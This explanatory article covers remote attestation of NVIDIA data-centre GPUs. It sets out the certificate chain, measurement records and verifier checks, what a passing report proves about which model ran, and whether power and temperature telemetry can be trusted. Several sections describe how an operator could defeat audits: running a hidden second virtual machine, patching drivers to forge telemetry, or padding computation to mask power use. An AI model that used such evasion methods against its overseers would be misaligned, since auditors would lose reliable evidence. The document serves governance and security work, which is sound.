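# Remote attestation of AI accelerators and what it proves about the model that ran

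## What is remote attestation, and what would it have to show about a model that ran?

Remote attestation lets a machine prove facts about the state of its hardware and software to a distant party. A chip in the machine records which firmware and software started, signs the record with a key that the machine's operator should be unable to extract, and provides the signed record for checking. Phones and laptops have done this for years. NVIDIA has since added the feature to its data-centre GPUs, which run many of the largest AI models, and this may make it possible to check remotely which model answered a question.

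An operator's own records cannot prove which model ran. A company can log each request and sign the log, but the software that writes the log is the software under suspicion. Sokolov (2026) describes this problem with self-reports in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*: "the witness is also the suspect". If the operator swaps in a cheaper model, the log stays well-formed and its signatures still verify, because a signature shows only which key signed the record. Evidence about the machine has to come from below the software that the operator controls.

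### The cryptographic vocabulary

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a standard function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. In attestation, a *measurement* is a hash of a component, such as a firmware image or a configuration, that the machine records to report later.

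A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, here usually a particular chip. Certificates form chains that end at a root key the checking party already trusts, such as the chip maker's. A *nonce* is a fresh random number the checking party sends. If the signed reply contains it, the reply is not a copy of an old one.

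### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard names for the participants come from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards. The *attester* is the machine being examined. It produces *evidence*, which here means signed measurements. The *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that the components should have, and issues a result. The *relying party* acts on that result, for instance by sending a confidential prompt or refusing to. The verifier relies on an *endorser*, normally the chip maker, to vouch for the signing key, and on a provider of reference values, normally whoever wrote the firmware or software. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and a customer's own program can be both verifier and relying party.

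*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) describes a typical exchange. The verifier sends a nonce to the attester, which passes it to a trusted hardware component. That component gathers the measurements and signs them together with the nonce. The verifier then checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways the result can reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester gets the result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties that ask for it. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses.

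The nonce shows only that the chip made the signature recently. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the signed values may be much older than the signature, and the machine's state may change immediately after signing. For example, a server that booted correctly on Monday can produce a newly signed report on Friday that describes Monday's boot.

When a machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and so on. Nothing measures the read-only code itself. It is part of the *root of trust*, the hardware and fixed code whose correctness the verifier has to assume, usually on the manufacturer's word.

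A matching hash identifies a program without describing what it does. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it to the identical binary, a verifier can compute the reference hash independently. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that for closed software, the verifier receives just a hash from the developer and can confirm only that something with that hash is running. The same limit applies to secret model weights. A customer who knows the hash can confirm that today's model is the same one that ran yesterday, or the one an auditor tested, but learns nothing else about it.

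### Protected machines, and why the GPU needs its own report

A measurement taken at launch would prove little if the operator could change the code afterward. Attestation of AI workloads therefore relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says a TEE should prevent outsiders from viewing or changing the data in use and from changing the code.

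The form that matters for large models is the *confidential virtual machine* (CVM). Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines under a program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all of their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX prevent this by having the processor encrypt each CVM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The processor also hashes the CVM's initial memory at launch. Its signed evidence about the CVM is called a *quote*. Everything outside the CVM, including the hypervisor, the server's operating system and its administrators, is called the *host*.

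This protection covers only the CPU and its encrypted memory. That is acceptable for a disk or a network card, because the virtual machine can encrypt whatever it sends them and they can work on ciphertext. But a GPU cannot multiply encrypted matrices at any useful speed, so code and data must eventually sit in its memory as plaintext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM-led security study of NVIDIA's system, gives this as the reason for extending the trusted boundary to the GPU. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* tells customers of its encrypted inference service that the prompt, the weights and the model's intermediate results all pass through the GPU's memory.

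NVIDIA's answer is *confidential computing mode*, which first appeared commercially in the H100 generation. It blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and sensitive registers, and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. But the CPU's quote covers only the virtual machine. The GPU is a separate computer with its own firmware and signing key, so a customer who wants to know its state needs a report from the GPU itself. Newer chips use the same arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which a relying party checks both an Intel quote and an NVIDIA GPU report.

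### One claim in five steps

A customer might send a prompt to an AI service and receive an answer with an attached statement that weights with a known hash produced the answer on an H100 in confidential computing mode. Five conditions must hold for that statement to be true, and each can fail even when the ones before it hold.

1. The chip is genuine. A real H100 signed the report, and not a program imitating one. The evidence is a signature whose certificates lead back to NVIDIA.
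2. The chip's firmware and configuration are as expected. A genuine H100 may be running old firmware with a known flaw, or have confidential computing mode switched off. Here the customer needs the chip's measurements, and reference values to set against them.
3. The chip served this confidential virtual machine. The GPU's report and the CPU's quote carry signatures from different keys, and a host could present a good GPU report from one server beside a virtual machine on another. Some further evidence has to join the two.
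4. That virtual machine loaded this model. The launch measurement covers initial memory, and tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights normally arrive later. Sokolov notes that attesting a model version requires the deployment to measure the model file itself, and that not all deployments do so.
5. This answer came from that model. Attestation certifies which software is installed, in the formulation of *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), and guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. The missing piece is evidence that ties a particular output, and preferably the input too, to the attested code.

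In a small experiment by Sokolov, the last two steps failed separately. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, a security chip that stores measurements and signs them on request. One register held a stand-in for the model's hash, and each signed quote also covered a nonce and the hash of the recorded outcome. An unaltered quote passed. When Sokolov changed the model's hash, the signature remained valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. When Sokolov kept the good quote and forged the outcome, the registers still matched but the outcome check failed. The experiment used no real hardware or weights, so it demonstrates the logic of the checks but not their strength against an attacker.

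Working services already perform part of the chain. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, describes a chat system in which the client requests evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. The client sends encrypted prompts only after confirming that the AMD processor and the H100 are genuine and in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine's launch measurement matches a hash the laboratory published. How much the client can learn about the model from these checks depends on whether the measured image also fixes which weights it will accept.

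In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of two versions of the customer's claim. The first is running inference inside a TEE so that a third party can confirm which model and configuration produced an output. Ansari considers this near-term, roughly two to three years from readiness. The second is a certificate for every output that binds it to its input, the weights and the TEE's configuration. This falls in a category that Ansari estimates will take five to ten years and further research.

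### What the design assumes about attackers

Confidential computing is meant to prevent an attacker who controls the host from reading or silently changing what happens inside a protected environment. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, this attacker may control the server's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and attached devices. The attacker may also read and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another, or pull it out of its slot. Current products may not fully provide this protection, since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the CPU technologies they rely on.

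Intel leaves denial-of-service attacks out of its security specification for TDX guests because the host decides how much processor time and memory the virtual machine gets and can always switch it off. A customer can therefore demand evidence before sending a prompt, but cannot force the operator to supply it.

Threat models for confidential computing differ on physical attacks. All of them exclude an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the silicon, but the Confidential Computing Consortium counts simpler physical attacks as in scope, such as listening in on a memory bus or plugging a malicious device into a port. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "physical attack" without qualification among the things its confidential computing does not protect against, along with side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). A design labeled "confidential computing" therefore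 may or may not be meant to withstand someone probing the memory bus.

NVIDIA also excludes a malicious virtual machine image, vulnerable inference code and an application that logs the customer's prompts. Attestation would accurately report the hash of any of these. The chip maker remains trusted throughout. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes mathematical proofs of inference as an alternative, objects that attestation only moves trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels. The objection is correct, but the move is still an improvement if the relying party has more reason to doubt the operator than the vendor.

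### Three uses of the claim

Customers value attestation for privacy. A client program checks the evidence, then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested virtual machine can read it, not the service's operator. Because keeping the prompt private matters more here than knowing which weights produced the response, this use depends mostly on the first three steps and a trustworthy program inside the virtual machine.

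When developers use attestation to protect their weights, the model's owner is the relying party, and the server must pass attestation before it receives anything. *RFC 9334* includes this case among its examples, with a manufacturer's service releasing a model, or the key to decrypt one, only after attestation succeeds. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar design, which was still at the research stage when published, in which a keyserver releases decryption keys only to a machine that has proved it runs signed and reviewed code. This arrangement doesn't require proof of where a particular answer came from.

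Auditors and regulators need the whole chain. A developer might want to show that the model it deploys is the one that passed an evaluation, or that required safeguards were running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes both claims. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a TEE, and gives the example of a self-driving car's operator proving in court that the model driving the car had been audited. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to a public agency that scores grant applications with a confidential model. An appeals board could confirm that the declared model processed the unaltered application using the declared scoring rubric, but it would need other methods to judge whether the score was fair.

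This last use also strains the threat model most, because the party under examination may own the building, the servers and the chips. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Gloria Z (2026) describes a gap in coverage as well in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a study from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An auditor may hold perfect evidence about one confidential virtual machine while the hypervisor starts another that runs a different model, and the first machine cannot detect it. Gloria Z roughly estimates that an operator who diverted one per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre this way would accumulate 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in the institute's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

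## How does a GPU measure and sign its own state?

A GPU produces a report about itself, which a customer uses to check that the chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA's version is the best documented, but the company keeps most of the firmware closed, and outsiders have had to reconstruct parts of the process. Gu and colleagues did this for the H100 by recording how NVIDIA's driver started the chip, extracting its reports and certificates, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting a single GPU from the newer Blackwell generation follows the same steps as on the H100 and returns results in the same format.

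### Secure boot and measurement

A GPU contains several small control processors besides the units that do the arithmetic. When the card powers on, these processors start in a fixed order. *Secure boot* checks each piece of firmware and runs it only if NVIDIA signed it. The GPU also measures what it loads, because NVIDIA has signed many firmware versions and a remote customer cannot see which one passed the check.

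An NVIDIA engineer gave the order in a developer-forum thread about the H100's root of trust:

1. An external root of trust, on boards that have one. This is a separate controller that owns the flash memory where the card's firmware sits, and it supervises updates to that memory.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the first to start on the GPU chip itself.
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU, manages its resources and answers attestation requests.
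4. The Secure Processor (SEC2), which decrypts and verifies data and commands arriving from the confidential virtual machine.

Where the external controller is present, it checks the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's own read-only code then checks it again.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how startup passes from the FSP to the GSP. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's CPU. Later the driver, the operating-system software that controls the GPU, sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a small firmware image, the image's SHA-384 hash, a signature and a public key. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the image, which then verifies and launches the GSP's main program. Anyone could sign their own firmware and supply the matching public key, so the FSP presumably recognises NVIDIA's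 key from something fixed in the chip.

The driver places these images in ordinary memory that the host can alter. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the first image before verifying it, which should stop the host from swapping the file between the check and the launch. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents any change to the running firmware until the next reset.

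Public accounts differ on which processor signs the report. The NVIDIA engineer named a partition of the GSP, the company's patents assign attestation to SEC2, and an NVIDIA conference talk assigned it to the FSP. Gu and colleagues argue that choosing between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole chip, but an outside auditor is still unsure which firmware to examine first.

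### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique *device identity key* into each GPU's fuses, which are bits that cannot be changed once set. Only the GPU's security hardware can read the key. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the *attestation key*. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the GPU derives this key by combining its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware. In outline:

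AK = KDF(s, m)

Here AK is the attestation key, s is the fused secret, m is the firmware measurement and KDF is a key derivation function. The same inputs always produce the same key, and changing either input produces an unrelated key.

If an attacker gets past secure boot and loads altered firmware, the measurement m changes, so the altered firmware never gets the key that the genuine firmware would have used. The GPU might still certify the new key, since the identity key that signs such certificates is in the same chip. The verifier therefore also checks that a firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which describes what a verification result can contain, lists this check separately.

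This design fails if someone extracts the fused secret, because they could then compute the attestation key for any firmware and sign anything with it. It also fails if the read-only boot code has a flaw that lets an attacker misreport m.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier collects them from two places:

| Certificate | Obtained from | Function |
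|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public attestation key; the device identity key signs it |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU; NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it |
| Provisioner | Driver | Identifies that provisioning authority |
| Model | Driver | Connects the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver | Signs itself and anchors the chain |

A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate and build a consistent chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

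### The request and the 64 records

The driver and the GPU communicate through the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF that lets one hardware component authenticate another and request its measurements. The driver is the requester, and a program on the GSP is the responder.

The driver and the GPU first use SPDM to set up an encrypted session. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret even though others can read their messages. The driver and the GPU derive all their later encryption keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on an H100. The security company CENSUS also counted 44 in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), its report on tests of H100s in Google's cloud.

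To attest a GPU, the requester sends it a nonce and asks for its measurements. The example commands in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* use a 32-byte nonce. The GPU returns a signed list of measurements in an SPDM reply, which NVIDIA uses unchanged as the attestation report.

The report has room for 64 measurement records, each containing a code for the measurement format, a size and a hash. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the boot firmware stored on the card. The GPU stores the measurements in registers that firmware can extend. Extending a register normally means hashing its old value together with the new measurement and storing the result, so later code can add measurements but cannot restore an earlier value.

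The hashes cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. They do not cover the driver itself, even though NVIDIA publishes "driver" reference values. A developer compiled and loaded a modified driver module for another purpose and found that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* confirmed that GPU attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

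CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could tamper with the setup of the encrypted session while the GPU's report still showed nothing wrong. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so evidence about it has to come from the CPU's side.

### Checking the report

The verifier makes several checks, all of which must succeed. The order varies slightly between tools. In the process Gu and colleagues observed, the verifier validated the certificates before requesting the report.

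**Nonce.** The verifier compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.

Next, the verifier checks each signature in the certificate chain, up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If an attacker extracted one GPU's identity key, NVIDIA could revoke that GPU's certificate without affecting other GPUs. The OCSP response has its own signature and nonce, which prevent a host from replaying a response from before the revocation.

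The verifier must check the report's signature using the public key in the attestation certificate. Until this check succeeds, anyone could have forged the nonce and the measurements.

The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads a file of reference values for each, called a *reference integrity manifest* (RIM). NVIDIA publishes the manifests through an online catalogue, which lists the driver manifest for one H100 release as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, according to an IETF wiki page. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. The verifier also confirms that no record number has a value in both manifests.

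NVIDIA also uses revocation to mark manifests for pre-release drivers, giving them a status called "certificate hold". According to NVIDIA's release notes, its online service used to pass GPUs running these drivers, but since December 2024 it has rejected them unless the client opts in. This policy change meant that the same evidence could pass in November and fail in December.

The verifier compares the records with the allowed values in the manifests. NVIDIA calls the allowed values "golden measurements" and the values from the live GPU "runtime measurements".

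Other verifiers may compare fewer records. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI workloads in protected CPU and GPU environments, used a verifier called trustee with an H200. Trustee did not support all of the H200's measurements, so *EnclaveX* skipped the unknown ones and checked the rest. This does little harm when measuring speed, as the paper did, but a relying party that sees only "attestation passed" would need to know which records the verifier had skipped.

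NVIDIA's attestation service returns the result in a standard format called an Entity Attestation Token. NVIDIA describes a bundle with one token for the overall result and one for each device. The service signs the tokens so that a relying party can check who issued them.

If everything succeeds, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which allows computations to start. This state protects a user from starting work by mistake on an unchecked GPU. However, CENSUS notes that the attestation report does not include the state, so it gives a remote party no evidence that anyone checked the GPU.

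### The result token

NVIDIA's current list defines 31 claims for each GPU. Most record whether a verification step succeeded, such as fetching a manifest, parsing the report or validating a signature. A smaller group describes the GPU, including its hardware model, unique identifier, driver and VBIOS versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No claim covers temperature or power, and none identifies the program or AI model that the GPU ran.

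Earlier versions combined several checks in one claim. In version 2.0, a single true-or-false value covered whether the report's certificate chain was valid, belonged to NVIDIA, had not expired, had not been revoked and matched the firmware identifier. Version 3.0 separates most of these checks, so a relying party can tell an expired certificate from a revoked one.

A newer format would also separate facts in the evidence from the verifier's judgements about them. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose this format in the draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The draft adds a claim that records the purpose of the check. An operator can attest a GPU through a management channel for routine maintenance, and this claim should prevent anyone from presenting that result as approval for a confidential workload.

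### A passing and a failing report from the same setup

A developer who posts as lripoll96, in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, published both outcomes for an H100 setup in Google's cloud. On 1 March 2026, after a full stop and start, the GPU passed with result code 0. The next day the virtual machine rebooted automatically, and attestation failed with code 12. The failing result included these values:

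| Check or claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware model | GH100 A01 GSP BROM |
| Driver version | 580.126.09 |
| VBIOS version | 96.00.CF.00.01 |
| Nonce matches | true |
| Report signature verified | true |
| Firmware identifier matches certificate | true |
| Driver manifest signature verified | true |
| VBIOS manifest signature verified | true |
| Measurements match | fail |
| Secure boot | null |
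| Debug status | null |

The mismatch was in record 9, labelled "Firmware", where the reference value began 4b3ed0f8 and the GPU's value began c80a9b62. The certificates led back to NVIDIA, the report was fresh and the signature was valid, so a verifier that stopped after checking signatures would have accepted this GPU.

The same two hashes had appeared in an earlier failure on 19 February. Random corruption would be unlikely to produce the same wrong hash twice, so lripoll96 reasonably suspected a repeatable difference in the GPU's state after a reboot. Further reboots did not fix the problem, but another full stop and start did. Nobody can tell from the hash what differed, so lripoll96 had to ask NVIDIA what record 9 contained.

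The two null values are a separate problem, which lripoll96 attributes to a known NVIDIA issue. In a passing example from NVIDIA's command-line tool, secure boot is "true", the result code is 0 and the message is "Ok". A relying party that requires secure boot should accept only "true", because a null value doesn't show that secure boot was on.

Legitimate repairs can also cause mismatches. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels through the fuses. Because the GPU measures its fuses, the repair changes the report. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as valid, so NVIDIA warned customers that attestation could fail and recommends upgrading the driver. Upgrading is safer than accepting an operator's explanation that a failure is "only the memory repair", because after the upgrade a repaired GPU should pass and a GPU with altered firmware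 should still fail.

### What a matching report establishes

A match means the measured firmware and configuration agree with values NVIDIA signed, but the firmware can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how genuine, normally booted H100s protect traffic to and from the CPU that would not change any hash.

Old firmware can also match, because the verifier selects the manifests for the versions listed in the report. A GPU running a two-year-old release is compared with the reference values for that release. It will pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the manifest or the relying party has set its own minimum version, which it can do because the token includes the version numbers. NVIDIA's command-line tool also accepts a policy file and fails the attestation if the claims do not satisfy it. A customer who checks only the overall result lets whoever runs the verifier decide which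 versions are acceptable.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in running firmware might leave the recorded hashes unchanged. NVIDIA's hardware is supposed to prevent changes to loaded firmware, but attestation depends on that protection and cannot confirm that it worked.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

Most of the firmware that produces the report is closed-source. NVIDIA has released the source code of its kernel driver modules and its attestation tools, so Gu and colleagues could watch requests enter the GPU and replies come out. They could not see the handover between the GSP and SEC2, and had to infer several functions from patents written in deliberately broad language.

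The manifests give an expected hash for each numbered measurement record, but lripoll96 could find no public documentation of what the numbers stand for. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table of what each record measures on ConnectX-9 network cards. A similar table for GPUs would help customers diagnose failures and let auditors see which parts of the configuration the attestation report leaves out.

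Even with such a table, an auditor could not calculate the reference values independently, because the firmware is closed. The developer with the modified driver asked whether he could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the forum reply did not offer a way. For now, customers can confirm that a GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, but they cannot check whether those values are correct.

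### How the scheme depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes the chip, fuses an identity key into it, signs its firmware, certifies its keys, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. Anyone who controlled the company's signing keys could certify a fake GPU or publish reference values for malicious firmware, and an ordinary verifier would accept either. Customers can choose where verification takes place, but that changes only part of their dependence on NVIDIA.

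The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) performs the entire verification online. The customer's software submits the GPU's evidence and receives signed tokens. According to NVIDIA, the service runs in an attested enclave. NVIDIA titles its guide to this option *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The service may be the most secure option for a customer worried about faulty or compromised verification software, but it adds no protection against NVIDIA. It also collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs it checks, so NVIDIA can learn which chips are being attested and from where.

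The local alternative compares the measurements on the customer's side, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still contacts NVIDIA's servers for manifests and revocation data. In mid-2025 NVIDIA announced that all three services would require API keys from 15 August that year, so even local verification would normally need an NVIDIA account.

If the local verifier runs inside the confidential virtual machine, a remote customer must trust the virtual machine's software, because that software produces the verdict on the GPU. The customer can avoid this by getting a signed token from the online service and checking its signature and nonce, or by requesting the raw GPU evidence and running a verifier elsewhere.

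Organisations with isolated networks can use Trust Outpost, an on-premises product that stores copies of the manifests and revocation data. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with the company. A stored manifest remains as reliable as its signature, but revocation data goes out of date, so a verifier using an old copy could accept a GPU that NVIDIA has since revoked.

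Google and Intel also offer verification tools, but neither provides an independent source of reference values for NVIDIA's firmware. Google publishes open-source code for checking GPUs locally, which customers can use instead of NVIDIA's verifier program. According to Intel, its attestation service checks the CPU evidence itself but sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online service in its combined CPU and GPU mode.

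## Do attestation reports cover temperature, power and clock speed?

Attestation reports from NVIDIA's GPUs do not cover them, since none of the claims NVIDIA lists for its attestation results gives a temperature, power draw or clock speed. The hardware measures these quantities, and data-centre operators constantly collect them as *telemetry*, the readings a device reports while it runs. But telemetry reaches operators separately from attestation reports, and NVIDIA does not describe the GPU signing it.

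Auditors have reason to want these readings, because a GPU that draws full power all night is working on something even if its owner reports that it was idle.

### Why a hash suits firmware but not temperature

A verifier can check firmware by its hash because the correct value stays the same. A GPU's temperature may be 61 degrees now and 62 a second later. Those two readings have unrelated hashes, and NVIDIA could not publish either hash as correct. The verifier would need the temperature itself and a rule for judging it, such as an allowed range.

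SPDM, the protocol that GPUs use to return measurements, permits raw values as well as hashes. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists both for the ConnectX-8 network card, with a four-byte firmware version in the first record and a 64-byte firmware hash in the second. The message format would therefore allow NVIDIA to include a temperature in a signed report. However, the rest of the scheme depends on fixed values, such as a firmware version.

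### Two paths in NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own monitoring service keeps telemetry and attestation apart. Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA made generally available in 2026, lets owners, operators and cloud tenants monitor data-centre GPUs free of charge. A program called an agent runs on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. It handles two kinds of data:

| | Telemetry | Integrity evidence |
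|---|---|---|
| Content | Power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory, errors | Identity, firmware and configuration |
| Frequency | Near real time | Daily or on demand |
| GPU's signature | None described | Yes |
| Compared with | Alert thresholds and past readings | NVIDIA's reference values |
| GPU generations | Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin | Blackwell, Vera Rubin |

The list of readings comes from the agent's documentation (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the service attests only systems outside confidential computing mode. Fleet Intelligence therefore doesn't offer both telemetry and attestation for the same protected machine, which an auditor of a confidential AI service would want.

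According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a reading passes from the GPU to the driver, then to NVML (a library for querying GPUs), then to a monitoring program called DCGM, and finally to the agent, which exports it. Everything after the GPU runs on the host.

An operator with administrator rights could alter the reading at any of those steps. A patched driver could report 40 degrees whatever the GPU measured. The operator could also replace the agent with a program that sends invented numbers or old readings, and the agent's public source code would make that program easier to write. Leaving data out is even easier, because NVIDIA's documented configuration options let whoever runs the host choose how often the agent collects data and which components report. NVIDIA's example configuration collects data every two minutes and leaves out events and one profiling component.

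*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about current GPUs, warning that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress their usage counters.

The integrity evidence passes through the same agent, but if the host changed it, the GPU's signature would no longer verify. The host can only withhold the evidence, and then the operator's dashboard should lack a current result. The daily check doesn't cover temperatures, so the readings reported for a GPU that passes may still have been false all day. This is acceptable for the product's intended use, since an operator monitoring its own GPUs has little reason to falsify the readings, but it becomes a problem if a regulator or customer relies on them.

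### The management controller

Servers have another path that avoids the host's operating system. A *management controller*, a small separate computer inside the server, monitors the hardware. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) specifies how this controller should communicate with GPUs. Engineers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google wrote the specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs.

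Under the specification, the controller first attests the GPU using SPDM. It authenticates the hardware and requests firmware measurements, which the GPU must be able to sign and recompute for each request. The controller then reads the temperature and power sensors about once a second using a different protocol, PLDM. The specification defines the type of each sensor and the component it belongs to, but it does not require the GPU to sign the readings.

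Someone who has taken over only the server's operating system cannot falsify these readings by patching the GPU driver, because the management controller can obtain them over separate wires. Whoever controls the management controller can still falsify them, and in a data centre that is normally the operator. Boards with several GPUs may add another controller to the path. DMTF, the standards body behind SPDM, describes such boards as having their own accelerator management controller, which another controller in the enclosure manages. A remote auditor would have to trust the firmware on both controllers or have it attested too.

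Some of the values on this path would suit ordinary attestation because they are settings or fixed properties, which a verifier could compare with reference values. For example, OpenBMC, an open-source project for management-controller firmware, has code that requests the rated power limit and the minimum and maximum clock speeds from NVIDIA GPUs. A signed maximum clock speed would show how fast a GPU was allowed to run, but not how fast it ran. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the undocumented records in NVIDIA's GPU reports already covers such limits.

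### What signed telemetry would need

A remote party could trust a reading only if the GPU signed it before the host could alter it and the sensor was part of the root of trust. With a sensor outside the root of trust, the signature would show only what number reached the signing processor. A temperature sensor inside the chip is hard to tamper with. But if a component elsewhere on the circuit board measures the power, someone with access to the board could alter its signal, and the GPU would sign the false value.

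Each reading would also need a timestamp. An auditor who sends one nonce a day learns about only one moment of that day. To cover the rest, the GPU could store a reading every second with a counter that the host cannot reset. It could hash each entry together with the previous one and sign the latest hash when a nonce arrives. If the operator deleted an hour of readings, the auditor would find a gap in the counter. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging.

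Each entry would also have to record which confidential virtual machine or session held the GPU. Otherwise, if four customers used a GPU in one day, the power log would not show which of them was using it at noon.

### What a trustworthy reading could show

With all of that in place, an auditor could learn roughly how busy a chip was, but not which weights it was running. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, kept an RTX 5090 under load for six hours to see whether its memory timings stayed stable. The GPU drew a median of 384 watts at 62 degrees Celsius, with median utilisation of 100 per cent and 26.5 GiB of memory in use. A GPU answering customers' prompts could produce similar figures.

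Power and temperature readings can sometimes narrow down the kind of model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Energon, which used a GPU's power and temperature to identify a language model's family and some of its design settings. But further training usually changes a model's weights but not its design. The two versions then perform the same kinds of operations on different numbers, so power readings would be a poor way to tell them apart. An operator could also run extra computation to disguise the pattern of power use.

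Telemetry is better suited to checking whether a GPU is idle when its operator says it is. For this, the auditor only needs to know that the readings are accurate, not what caused them.

### Timing the GPU's answers to puzzles

Researchers have looked for ways to infer whether a GPU is in use without relying on telemetry or the GPU maker's keys. The usual method is to give the GPU a task and time its reply, which should arrive late if another program is using the same parts of the chip.

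Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the host nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. They tested four kinds of challenge. In a hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input x such that

H(x) < target

where H is a hash function. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average. The challenger can therefore adjust the amount of work by changing the target, and can check an answer with one hash. Because finding a solution involves luck, the times vary widely and the challenger needs many samples.

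Another puzzle uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic. On an H100, the GPU multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows. The challenger can verify a claimed product C = AB without repeating the work by choosing a random vector r and checking that

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³ for matrices with n rows. A wrong product can pass by chance, so the challenger repeats the check with new vectors, five times in these experiments.

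The third challenge makes the GPU square a large number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the previous result, so more processors do not finish a chain sooner. Completion times vary much less than for the hash puzzle, but the challenge mainly occupies the GPU's general-purpose cores instead of the tensor cores that handle most matrix multiplication.

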